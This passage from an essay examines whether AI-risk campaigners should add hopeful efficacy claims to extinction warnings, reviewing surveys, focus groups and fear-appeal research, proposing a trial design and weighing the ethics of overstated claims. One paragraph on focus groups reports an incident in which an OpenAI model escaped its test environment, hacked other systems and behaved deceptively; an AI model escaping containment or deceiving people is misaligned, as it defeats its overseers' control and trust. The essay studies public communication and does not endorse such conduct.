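Few of these people responded to a very bleak message by deciding the danger was smaller. But they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and the talk may have put some of them off.

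The survey also had no questions about efficacy or action. For the main question, respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers don't show whether they thought anyone could stop the companies.

Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious were less receptive. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of groups, held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear. The first round tested the argument that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because the technology executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

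In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real event, the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also small, and Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the old or new script. The incident is a likely explanation for the change, but Engagious has not isolated its effect.

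In the first round, people supported the proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so fear was not necessary for their support. Some liberals in the second round doubted that regulation would work, expecting companies to flout it or the government to enforce it badly. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". She already favoured regulation and doubted only its response efficacy, which is the kind of doubt an efficacy message is supposed to address.

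### Disbelief, distance or helplessness

Someone who favours hopeful framing could argue that extinction scored low because people who hear that everyone may die see nothing they can do about it and turn away. Trippenbach and his colleagues similarly suggest that reminders of death make people defensive. They acknowledge that they infer this from research in other fields and have no direct evidence about AI.

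Disbelief in the risk would produce the same scores. A person who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy will not write to a representative about it, even if she thinks letters are effective. Telling her that a treaty is achievable would not persuade her to act, because she doesn't believe in the danger it is meant to prevent.

In the focus groups, a real incident made people take the warnings more seriously without any new promise of success, which suggests that disbelief matters. A study reported in PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* also suggests this. If disbelief is the main obstacle, speakers should focus on the evidence for the danger before they say anything hopeful.

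Another possibility is that people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe one day but feel that it doesn't concern them yet. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested part of this idea by giving people different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

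This suggests that speakers gain little by giving an earlier date. But the study was about jobs, and ScienceBlog notes that Menon and Zhang did not test whether people found the forecasters credible. Someone who doubts a forecast has no reason to worry more when its date is sooner.

A danger can also feel remote because it is hard to picture. In an honours project that Tabi Ward led, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI risks. Some stories followed a single victim, and others described the same problem with statistics. All increased concern, but the stories about a victim increased it more, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only one set in a hypothetical future, was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. So people can take an imagined AI disaster seriously if it happens to a particular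 person, though this story was not about extinction.

Listeners may still feel helpless, and the same person may be doubtful, detached and discouraged at once. But the low scores alone are not a reason for speakers to add hope. Justifying that would require evidence that extinction warnings are more effective when people also hear that action can work.

### What nobody has tested

The table shows what each study varied and measured.

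| Study | Participants | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | 1,200 Americans | Emotion | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Americans | Good or bad news about AI and the environment | Policy support, choice of appliances |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Over 10,000 Americans and Britons | Topic | Worry |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Topic and style | Which messages people thought would move them |
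| Social Change Lab | 3,467 Britons | Topic | Willingness to act, petition signing |
| Engagious | Focus groups | Evidence for the danger, between rounds | Reactions and discussion |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | Nothing (before and after) | Perceived risk, priority |
| Menon and Zhang | Survey respondents | Forecast date | Worry about jobs, policy views |
| Ward | 1,794 people in three countries | One victim or statistics | Concern |

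None of these researchers varied threat and efficacy independently, and none measured whether people were still acting weeks or months later. Roniger's experiment came closest to varying the two independently, but no group read about a remedy without also reading about a catastrophe. So nobody has tested the first premise of the argument for hope on AI.

### A trial that would test it

A suitable trial would use the four-group factorial design from health research. Each group would read either the extinction warning or a mild account of AI's problems, such as chatbots that make mistakes, followed by either ending A or ending B. A fifth group would read the extinction warning followed by ending C, the overstated promise. Everyone would then get the same invitation to write to a representative.

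The necessary sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.15 between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 700

people. The main question, though, is whether the warning has a larger effect when it comes with an efficacy claim. Answering it means comparing two differences, each between two groups, which doubles the required number to about 1,400 per group. The fifth group is only for comparing ending C with ending B, so 700 people are enough.

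| | No efficacy claim (A) | Supported claim (B) | Overstated claim (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild account | 1,400 | 1,400 | none |
| Extinction warning | 1,400 | 1,400 | 700 |

The total would be 6,300 people. Comparing the two groups without an efficacy claim would test the word "only". If the extinction warning had no effect there, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.07, which would rule out all but very small benefits or harms. The warning would have backfired, as campaigners fear, if it made people less willing to act than the mild account did.

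Recruiting 6,300 people would cost a manageable sum, between about $26,000 and $52,000. This estimate is based on Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, which set aside $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments in Britain and the United States. That comes to about $8 a person if 1,600 is the total, or $4 if it is the number in each country.

Measuring the effect on letter writing might require a larger sample. About a third of the control group in the climate megastudy wrote a letter, and from there an effect of 0.15 means a rise of about seven percentage points. The most effective climate exercises raised the rate by only four or five. Detecting an interaction of four points would require about 18,000 people across the four main groups.

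Opinions are easier to change than actions, but it would still be a mistake to target only opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people. The effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on petition signing, so a message that wins the most agreement may not produce the most signatures.

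Several other details would make the results easier to interpret:

- Different writers should produce several versions of each text, so that the outcome does not depend on one article, as it did in Roniger's experiment.
- The mild account should be as interesting as the warning, to avoid the uneven dropout in the climate megastudy.
- A few days beforehand, participants should say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how soon it might come and whether a treaty could prevent it.
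- After reading, they should answer the same questions and say how frightened they feel. This would also show whether the efficacy claims were believed. Sinclair and colleagues found that messages about the impact of climate actions reliably raised the impact people thought those actions had, but a treaty on AI may be harder to believe in.

Asking people to estimate the danger before they read a message would help distinguish disbelief from denial. A sceptic would give a low estimate from the start, and an efficacy claim should barely change it. Someone in denial would lower their estimate after reading a frightening message, and an efficacy claim should make that drop smaller.

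To measure lasting action, the researchers could send every participant an invitation to a public meeting after one month and a new petition after six months, each with a personal link. They could then count attendance and signatures for everyone who started the trial, including those who ignored the emails. Unlike the climate megastudy, this method would not depend on people answering a follow-up survey.

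Ending C is harder to follow up because it makes an unsupported claim, and researchers should tell participants so afterwards. If they do this on the same day, they can't learn whether the promise would have kept people active for six months, but if they wait, several hundred people may spend those months acting on it. It would be better to correct the claim immediately and follow only the other four groups, even though the trial would then show only the immediate effect of overstating the case.

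## What happens if the efficacy claim is not true?

The case for unsupported efficacy claims rests on an easily missed assumption, that the recommended action works. People act when they believe an action will work, so persuading them is useful if it does. A tetanus vaccine works, so people who get vaccinated because they believe in it are protected. But if people spend an evening writing letters in support of a treaty that letters cannot bring about, the danger is as great as before.

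### What the trials asked people to do

Fear-appeal researchers have rarely had to worry about the gap between perceived and actual efficacy, because they mostly recommended actions that work. Of the 158 comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed, 33 were about HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, 30 about vaccines, other diseases or weight, 29 about smoking and 16 about cancer. Doctors already knew that condoms, vaccines and quitting smoking save lives. If a message made more people intend to do these things, researchers could reasonably assume it would do some good.

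Bigsby and Albarracín recorded what each message claimed about the action, but not whether the claim was true. Researchers sometimes cast doubt on a remedy by saying something true. Smerecnik and Ruiter, for example, warned that people can catch HIV while using a condom.

Breast self-examination is a less comfortable example. In a 2004 experiment by Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues, some women read that self-examination was hard to do and less effective at detecting cancer, while others read a more encouraging message. Two years earlier, the final results of a Shanghai trial with about 266,000 women had shown that teaching women to examine their breasts did not reduce deaths from breast cancer and led to more biopsies of harmless lumps. The discouraging message may therefore have been more accurate, but a psychologist who judged the messages by how many women intended to examine themselves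 would have preferred the encouraging one.

An experimenter testing the effects of an untrue claim over time would have to persuade people that an action works, let them discover that the evidence does not support this, and see what they do next. Bigsby and Albarracín do not describe any trial of this kind. They note that few researchers try to lower people's belief in a remedy, probably because many consider it unethical.

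### The speaker's calculation

Leaving aside whether deceiving people is wrong in itself, a speaker who is tempted to overstate an action's chances could weigh the consequences like this:

net benefit = (extra people acting × actual efficacy × value at stake)
− (chance of exposure × cost of lost trust)
− (value of what those people would otherwise have done)

Actual efficacy here means how much one person's action reduces the danger. Exposure means the audience learns that the evidence did not support the claim.

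Experiments on fear appeals help to estimate the number of extra people acting, but nothing else in the formula. Suppose that 20 per cent of 1,000 listeners would write a letter after a bare warning, and that adding an efficacy claim has an effect of d = 0.2. This is roughly the gap that the largest meta-analyses found between warnings with and without such a claim. Bigsby and Albarracín converted odds ratios to d by taking the logarithm and dividing by 1.81, and reversing this gives a percentage:

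odds without the claim = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

odds with the claim = 0.25 × e^(0.2 × 1.81) ≈ 0.36

share with the claim = 0.36 / 1.36 ≈ 26%

About 264 people now write letters instead of 200. If letters have no effect, the 64 extra ones achieve nothing.

The harms remain even if the extra letters do no good. To compare them using invented numbers, take as a unit the good that one useful letter does. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the claim is exposed as false, and that exposure would lose the campaign future help worth 100 units. The expected loss is 20 units. Suppose also that a quarter of the 64 extra writers would otherwise have spent the time helping a local campaign group, and that each person's help would have been worth two units. That adds a loss of 32 units.

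| How much good a letter does | Gain from extra letters | Expected loss of trust | Other work lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 64 | −20 | −32 | +12 |
| Half a unit | 32 | −20 | −32 | −20 |
| None | 0 | −20 | −32 | −52 |

The table compares the overstated claim with no claim, which makes overstating look better than it should. The speaker could also have used ending B, the supported claim. If ending B would get 240 people to write, overstating adds only 24 letters. Six of those extra writers would otherwise have helped the local group, so even if every letter does a full unit of good, the net result is 24 − 20 − 12 = −8.

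How much other work people give up depends on what the speaker asks them to do. Writing a five-minute letter takes very little time from other work, but someone who leaves a job to organise a hopeless campaign gives up a great deal. A false efficacy claim can also keep campaigners from noticing their mistake. If they measure success by the number of letters sent, they will see that number rise and ask for more letters.

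The speaker cannot be sure of the 64 extra writers either. Congress gave nearly a billion dollars to the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which advertised to American teenagers from 1998 to 2004. Robert Hornik and his colleagues evaluated the campaign and found no sign that it had reduced marijuana use, and some evidence that young people who saw more of the advertisements became less firmly opposed to the drug. The evaluation did not test false efficacy claims, and marijuana has little in common with AI, but the result gives campaigners reason to doubt their forecasts of how many people a message will persuade.

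### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

The closest experiment to ending C, the overstated promise, was about a vaccine and did not use a fear appeal. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60 per cent effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40 per cent.

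At first, the confident announcement made no difference to people's willingness to get vaccinated or their trust in the representative. After the bad news, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had read the confident version (d = 0.34 for each). Until then, these people had apparently seen nothing wrong with it, which is some evidence against MIRI's belief that audiences know when someone is manipulating them.

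The experiment may have been too small to detect an initial advantage for confidence of about d = 0.2, the effect size in the calculation above. After the bad news, the group that had read the confident version was less willing to get vaccinated than the other group, but the difference was small (d = 0.20) and not statistically significant. The difference in trust was larger and clearer.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, report a larger and cleaner test. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people in Britain information about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. Everyone except a control group saw an estimate of its effectiveness or its safety. Some saw a single figure, while others saw the same figure with a range around it. Adding the range did not make people less willing to get vaccinated.

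Participants then read that the vaccine had done worse than expected, with results at the bad end of the range. Those who had seen a range for effectiveness were now more willing to get vaccinated than those who had seen only the single figure. For safety, the difference was in the same direction but not quite significant. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say they had expected the new results, which probably explains why the news deterred fewer of them.

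Charlotte Dries, who studies how scientists communicate uncertainty, says in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that there was "a lot of over-claiming" during the pandemic. In an experiment by Dries and her colleagues, a fictional health authority announced that a vaccine did not cause heart inflammation and later had to reverse that claim. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start.

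The experiments by Dries and by Batteux and colleagues suggest that a speaker who overstates a claim will lose more trust if it fails. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the speaker, but their results suggest that overstating can also leave people less willing to act once the claim fails. In all three experiments, the speaker could have been honestly mistaken, whereas the speaker of ending D doubts the claim while making it. If people discovered that doubt, it would probably do more damage, though these experiments can't show how much. The experiments also involved imaginary vaccines and measured people's reactions within minutes, so they don't show how long these effects would last.

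### What it costs to admit doubt

A speaker's fear that doubt will sound like incompetence is mostly unfounded for ordinary statistics, though it may still lead them to prefer sounding certain. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) describe five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first four combined, giving a numerical range around a figure slightly lowered trust in the figure (d = −0.15) and barely changed trust in its source (−0.03). Saying vaguely that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust in both more (−0.55 and −0.21).

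In the fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others saw the same figure with a range from 3.7 to 4.1. The range did not significantly affect readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians. A follow-up study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that vague statements of doubt made information seem less trustworthy than numerical ranges did.

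AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* tells people interested in AI that expressing uncertainty in numbers "is fine" when they talk to the public. That conclusion may be too hasty, because statisticians can measure unemployment, whereas the chance that letters will lead to an AI treaty is a judgement on which informed people disagree. Audiences seem to dislike this kind of uncertainty most. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found a negative effect when communicators reported disagreement among experts (d = −0.12). Communicators who admitted gaps in knowledge became slightly more credible (0.09). The negative effect is small, so an AI campaigner probably loses little by mentioning the disagreement.

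The newest overview, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), is also reassuring. It combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of the studies, expressing uncertainty made no detectable difference. Most of the studies used invented communicators, however, so they are weaker evidence about a campaigner whom the audience already likes or dislikes.

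Averages like these can also hide opposite reactions. According to Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, people's reactions to a speaker's doubts depend partly on what they already believe. The researchers expected people to lose trust in a speaker who expresses uncertainty about evidence they agree with. If the same is true of AI campaigns, expressing doubt would reduce trust most among existing supporters, who are also most likely to write a letter.

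Admitting that a remedy has real drawbacks is harder than giving a range around a statistic. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments from 2021 in which Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues tested the effects of such admissions on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. When people read an open account of a COVID-19 vaccine's negative features, they became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance was hardly more persuasive, as Stedtnitz and colleagues point out. People who read that the vaccine was "sufficiently effective" were about as reluctant to take it as people who read that it was less effective than a flu vaccine.

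This is the best evidence that honesty about drawbacks makes people less willing to act, and the effect would probably be larger for AI. The main drawback of writing to a representative is that it may well achieve nothing, which is worse than any drawback of Petersen's vaccine. A speaker who admits this should expect fewer letters, but may keep the audience's trust for the next request. Petersen's team made the same argument about future vaccinations and health crises.

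Other evidence suggests that doubt can discourage action. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Morton and colleagues in which people were less willing to take environmental action when they saw the risk of extreme weather expressed as a range instead of a single figure. They also cite work by Joslyn and LeClerc on weather forecasts, where openness about uncertainty led people to take more precautions when they needed them and fewer when they did not. Some of the actions that doubt discouraged in the forecasting study were therefore unnecessary, and a speaker who discourages people from writing letters likewise does no harm if the letters achieve nothing.

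Expressing doubt can also mislead people. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes what happened after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its wording on vaccines in 2025. Researchers found that even small changes in official language can have large consequences for trust and vaccination. When the evidence for a remedy is strong, an official who sounds unsure of it misinforms the public as much as one who exaggerates. This doesn't support ending C, because the speaker of ending C lacks strong evidence.

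### Cases in which overconfidence cost little

People do not always penalize speakers whose confident claims turn out to be wrong. Batteux and colleagues mention a study of geological forecasts in which people did not judge confident forecasters more harshly than cautious ones after an unlikely event. In a study of investments, people had less trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and turned out to be wrong, but they did not withdraw their money.

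Neither case is very close to AI. Investors can look at a fund's past returns and judge it sound even if the forecaster was careless. Someone who hears a warning about AI has no such record to check, so she relies heavily on the judgement of whoever gives it. If she catches a speaker exaggerating how well the remedy works, she has reason to wonder whether the speaker also exaggerated the danger.

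Another forecasting study that Batteux and colleagues cite is somewhat closer, because it concerned a disaster that people hoped to prevent. Participants learned of a terrorist attack and then saw what intelligence forecasters had predicted. They found forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less deserving of blame. But the forecasters were predicting a danger, whereas the speaker of ending C overstates a remedy.

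Real campaigns are harder to interpret. In late February 2020, US surgeon general Jerome Adams told the public to stop buying masks, saying that they did not stop ordinary people from catching the coronavirus and that health workers needed them. In early April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised everyone to cover their faces in public. In *Communicating risky science when the public isn't inclined to trust*, Van Witsen uses masks as an example of the problem officials face when the science is unsettled, since playing down uncertainty may cause distrust once the advice changes.

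It is unclear how much the reversal reduced trust. Nearly everyone in the country heard both pieces of advice, so there is no comparison group. Officials had also learned before the reversal that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. The mask advice also differs from ending C in that it played down a remedy instead of exaggerating one. It resembles ending C in that officials had a practical reason, the shortage of masks, for wanting the public to believe what they said.

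A survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines suggests that distrust can spread. According to *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61 per cent felt that important information was missing, and about 91 per cent blamed communication they could not understand. People who refuse a vaccine have a motive to blame officials, so these answers are weak evidence about causes. But if distrust does spread this way, a speaker who exaggerates the power of letters also risks the credibility of other people, including researchers who had nothing to do with the claim.

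### How would anyone find out?

Researchers publish the effectiveness of vaccines, but nobody will ever publish how much one letter did for an AI treaty. Campaigners can give the letters some of the credit if no catastrophe comes, and if one does, there may be nobody left to expose the claim. A vague promise about AI could therefore go unexposed for much longer than a false claim about a vaccine. A speaker who made only vague promises could reasonably put the chance of exposure in the calculation well below one in five. Even if that chance were zero, the table's net benefit for letters that do half a unit of good would be 32 − 32 = 0.

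More specific promises are easier to check. The promise of a treaty in ending C becomes less believable with every year that passes without one. The speaker's doubts can also become public, because many people who warn about AI publish their estimates of the danger or discuss them in interviews. Critics of these warnings, such as Andrew Ng, have a reason to look for those estimates and can easily contrast a gloomy one with a cheerful promise.

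The loss would also matter more to a movement than to a clinic that gives a single injection. A treaty campaign has to go back to the same people for years to ask for another letter, a donation or a day at a protest. Each time, they may remember that what they did last time did not achieve what the speaker promised.

### Tiny odds and huge stakes

A defender of overstated claims may reply that when everyone's life is at stake, people should act even if they are very unlikely to succeed. In the earlier example, a letter with a one in ten million chance of bringing about a treaty still saved 80 lives on average. On this view, it hardly matters that ending C exaggerates the odds, because people should write anyway.

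If the odds and the stakes are enough to justify writing a letter, the speaker can state them. The speaker could say, for example, "Your letter will almost certainly change nothing. There is a very small chance that it tips the balance, and if it does, it could help save billions of people." If this reasoning convinces the speaker, listeners deserve the chance to judge it too. Confidence may also help a campaign succeed, but in that case the speaker can truthfully say that the campaign's chances improve as more people join.

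This answer is incomplete, because people may not respond to small probabilities in proportion to their size. When Stedtnitz and colleagues told participants that the rate of serious side effects was 6 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000, many hardly reacted. Even among those who had seen only the single figure, 36 per cent said the vaccine was about as safe as they had expected. If people treat a tripled risk as no change, they may also treat one in ten million as zero. An overstated claim would then produce some letters that a truthful one would not, and those letters would have a small chance of doing enormous good.

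Huge stakes alone would still not make overstating worthwhile, because they multiply the harm as well as the benefit. The trust the campaign loses and the other work people give up would also have helped prevent the catastrophe. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, the +12 in the table would become +12,000 and the −20 would become −20,000, but no negative result would become positive. A speaker who counts a one in ten million chance that a letter brings about a treaty must also count a similarly small chance that exposure of the overstatement ruins a later campaign with better prospects. Which chance is larger depends on how well letters work and how likely people are to find out, not on the number of lives at stake.

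## Could it be right to make an efficacy claim one does not believe?

Evidence that a message persuades people does not show that using it is right. A surgeon may find that more patients agree to an operation when she calls it risk-free, but she still shouldn't call it that if some patients die. Likewise, if ending D brought in twice as many letters as ending B, a speaker would still have to decide whether it was right to lie to get them.

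In *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research*, Kim Witte wrote that health campaigners like to call their work education, but that their real goal is to manipulate people into healthy behaviour. She wanted her field to work out when such manipulation is ethical.

The strong form of the argument for hope therefore depends on its moral premise, that the good of motivating people outweighs the harm and wrong of making an unsupported claim. The harms include lost trust and wasted effort. But many people think deceiving someone is also wrong in itself, even if she never finds out and loses nothing by it. If they are right, a speaker can't justify ending D just by showing that nobody will discover the truth.

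### Lies, unsupported claims and requests

Ending D is a lie, because the speaker says letters will help bring about a treaty but believes they won't. Ending C is harder to classify. Its speaker thinks a treaty is possible, so the promise might come true, but has no good reason to make it.

Stephen John (2018), in *Scientific deceit*, calls this kind of claim "wishful speaking". He imagines an epidemiologist who says that a vaccine is safe without enough evidence, because she wants parents to keep vaccinating their children and even an unsafe vaccine would do more good than harm. John considers this deceitful because her claim falls short of her field's standards of evidence and she makes it for the benefits of being believed, whether or not it is true. The speaker of ending C does the same with a treaty. John does not count honest mistakes as deceit, so an over-optimistic campaigner who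 sincerely thinks the evidence is good is not being deceitful.

On John's account, a scientist's private beliefs don't affect whether she speaks properly. A geologist who believes in biblical creation speaks properly when she reports well-established facts about the distant past, even if she doubts them. Similarly, a spokesperson who privately expects failure could properly report solid evidence that letters lead to treaties. The problem with endings C and D is that their speakers have no such evidence.

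John wrote about scientists, whom people trust because they expect scientists to report only what the evidence supports. He points out that people don't necessarily expect this of a used-car salesman. A volunteer with a placard may fall between the two, but someone who introduces himself as an AI researcher is asking to be trusted as a scientist. John also thinks all deceit is wrong, other things being equal, because the deceiver treats other people's beliefs as a mere means to an end.

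A speaker can also encourage people without making any claim. "Write to your representative" is a request, so it can't be true or false. But if a man asks a friend to help push his car, she will assume he thinks it can move. Listeners will similarly assume that a speaker who asks for letters thinks they might do some good. If the speaker does think so, the request is honest even when the odds are poor. A speaker who is sure that letters are useless misleads people by asking for them, though many would consider this less bad than lying.

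### The case for an exception

The most famous defence of useful falsehoods is in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates suggests telling the citizens of an ideal city that they were all born from the earth, and that a god mixed gold into the souls of the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. This "noble lie" would make citizens care for the city and accept their places in it. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates compares falsehoods to drugs that only doctors should handle.

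It is hard to defend ending D by comparing the campaigner to a doctor who understands the danger better than her patients do and deceives them for their own good. A doctor should at least think that the drug she prescribes works, whereas the speaker of ending D expects the treaty campaign to fail.

Consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, can make a better case for such a claim. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his intended victim was hiding. If saving one life can justify a lie, saving eight billion surely can. But the murderer has no claim to the information, whereas the campaigner deceives the people she wants to protect.

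A closer comparison is a flight attendant on a burning plane who tells passengers that everyone will get out if they stay calm, though she thinks only half will. She deceives them for their own sake, and few survivors would hold it against her. But staying calm does help them escape, she has no time to explain the odds, and the deception is over in minutes. Campaigners for an AI treaty have years to explain themselves, and they would have to keep up the deception for just as long.

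Confidence in success can also make success more likely. *Climate Change*, a 2014 paper by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon, describes someone who must jump over a crevasse to continue. She doesn't know whether she can, but she is more likely to make it if she believes she will. Suppose her chance is 60 per cent if she is confident and 40 per cent if she is not. A companion who says "You'll definitely make it" exaggerates, but may save her life.

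This is the best argument for ending C, since a campaign that looks likely to win attracts members and politicians. But the argument works for the jumper only if she has to jump. If she could walk around the crevasse or wait for rescue, she would need to know that even at her most confident she has a 40 per cent chance of falling. Someone deciding whether to give her weekends to a treaty campaign does have other options.

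### Misleading people towards the truth

Another argument for permission comes from John, who denies in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open or honest. Figdor (2023), who rejects this conclusion in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, says John starts from how ordinary people learn from experts. On this account, someone who believes climate scientists assumes that claims which meet scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions work well enough for their announcements to meet those standards.

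People who have an idealised picture of science may abandon the second assumption when they see how scientists really work. In 2009, for example, private emails between climate scientists became public, including one in which a scientist wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) explains in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that the emails looked damning but contained nothing like fraud. Openness had given people a reason to doubt something true. John therefore thinks scientists may sometimes "well-lead" the public into believing what is well established, such as by giving a more precise figure than the evidence supports.

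This does not permit ending C, because the rule John proposes in place of honesty is that scientists should not engage in wishful speaking. He would let a scientist leave out a complication so that people believe something well supported, but he would not let her assert something poorly supported because believing it would be useful.

In *Educational Falsehoods*, the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre (2025) builds on John's work and defends some deliberate deception. One example is the "hole" in the ozone layer, which was actually a region over the Antarctic where the ozone had become very thin. Satellite images used colours that exaggerated the boundary, and people who knew little about the stratosphere could picture a hole in a shield. Some may have believed in a literal hole, but they also learned something true and urgent, that the layer protecting them was badly damaged.

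Lepoutre would permit such falsehoods only under strict conditions. People must understand the subject better overall after hearing the falsehood. There must be no honest way to get the same benefit, which is most likely when the subject is complex and pressing, the public knows little about it, and others are spreading confusion. The communicators must also be accountable for how they use this freedom.

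A defender of ending C could try to meet the first condition with Witte's model. If frightened people deny a danger when they see no remedy, then a false belief about letters might help them keep a true and far more important belief about AI.

The experiments on AI give little support to this argument. In Roniger's study, people who read the article without any hope in it rated the risk highest, so they did not need a comforting falsehood to take the danger seriously. Ending C is also wrong about the letter's likely effect, which matters to a listener deciding whether to write one. The ozone images were wrong about the shape of the damage, but nobody needed to know that shape to decide what to do.

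### The duty not to leave people helpless

Someone who frightens people has some responsibility for the state she leaves them in. Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004), in *Fear appeals in social marketing*, worry that fear campaigns cause lasting anxiety among those most at risk and complacency among people outside the target group. They also worry that the campaigns widen inequality, because better-off people respond to them more than poorer and less educated people do. NCCHPP's *Guilt, Fear, Stigma and Knowledge Gaps* (2017) summarises Nurit Guttman and Charles Salmon's framework of eight themes to help health campaigners spot such ethical problems.

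These worries also apply to AI. A software engineer who hears a warning can change jobs, and a rich listener can fund research. But a retired bus driver may be left frightened and able to do little except write letters, so a speaker might feel she owes him some hope.

Other writers defend frightening campaigns. *Is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns* (Chapman, 2018) argues that one of the usual objections, taken to its conclusion, would make even poison labels unethical. Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild argue that fear can help people make their own choices, since someone who grasps a risk only as a statistic may not really understand it. But according to passages quoted by BioEdge, they do not extend this defence to deceiving people or exaggerating risks. *In Public Health's Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep* (Fairchild and Bayer, 2021) adds that people may dismiss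 even an ethically justified fear campaign as political manipulation.

The debate about fear is mostly over whether campaigners may upset people with the truth, so neither side's case justifies an unsupported efficacy claim. The duty not to leave people helpless doesn't justify one either. If letters do nothing, the bus driver is as helpless after ending D as he was before. He only feels less helpless, and has less reason to look for something better to do.

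The listener's feelings still matter. If a danger is certain and nothing can be done about it, a comforting lie may be kinder than the truth, as it might be at a deathbed. But that is a reason not to frighten him at all. A speaker who raises the alarm and then soothes him with a claim she believes is false has to explain why she didn't leave him alone. If she needed him frightened enough to act, then she is no longer lying to comfort him.

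In The Irish Times' *Climate defeatism* (2022), McKinnon said that despair could leave her students incapable of action, but also that "You can't sugar the pill". In her 2014 paper, she proposes countering despair by showing people that their reasons for it are mistaken. On her account, hope requires only the belief that a good outcome is possible, so people can hope even when that outcome is very unlikely. Many despair because they think that cutting their own emissions makes no difference to the climate, and McKinnon argues that this is false.

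McKinnon borrows an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A torture machine has 1,000 switches. Flipping one supposedly adds too little current for the victim to feel, but flipping all of them causes terrible pain. Kagan replies that if no single switch made a noticeable difference, the victim would feel no worse after the last than before the first. Since he does feel worse, at least one switch must have made a noticeable difference. In the same way, McKinnon argues, at least one person's emissions must have made climate change perceptibly worse, and nobody can be sure that their own will not do so next. She concludes that campaigners can describe the problem accurately without worrying about giving people good grounds for this kind of despair.

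McKinnon's argument only partly applies to letters. Emissions together do warm the planet, so some of them must matter, but we don't know whether all the letters together would produce an AI treaty. They might do nothing, just as flipping all 1,000 switches does nothing if the machine's power cable has been cut. The speaker of ending B can therefore use the argument, but the speaker of ending D can't, because that speaker thinks no treaty will come in time.

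Even sound reasons may not motivate people, and McKinnon admits that philosophical arguments may do little or nothing to strengthen anyone's will. Other philosophers doubt that despair is always something to cure. Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* argues that despair is a rational response to the climate crisis. Menges and Altehenger's *The Value of Climate Despair* argues that it can be an especially apt way to recognise how severe the harm is. If they are right, a speaker who talks people out of despair with a false promise may also leave them less aware of how bad things are.

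### What deception takes from the listener

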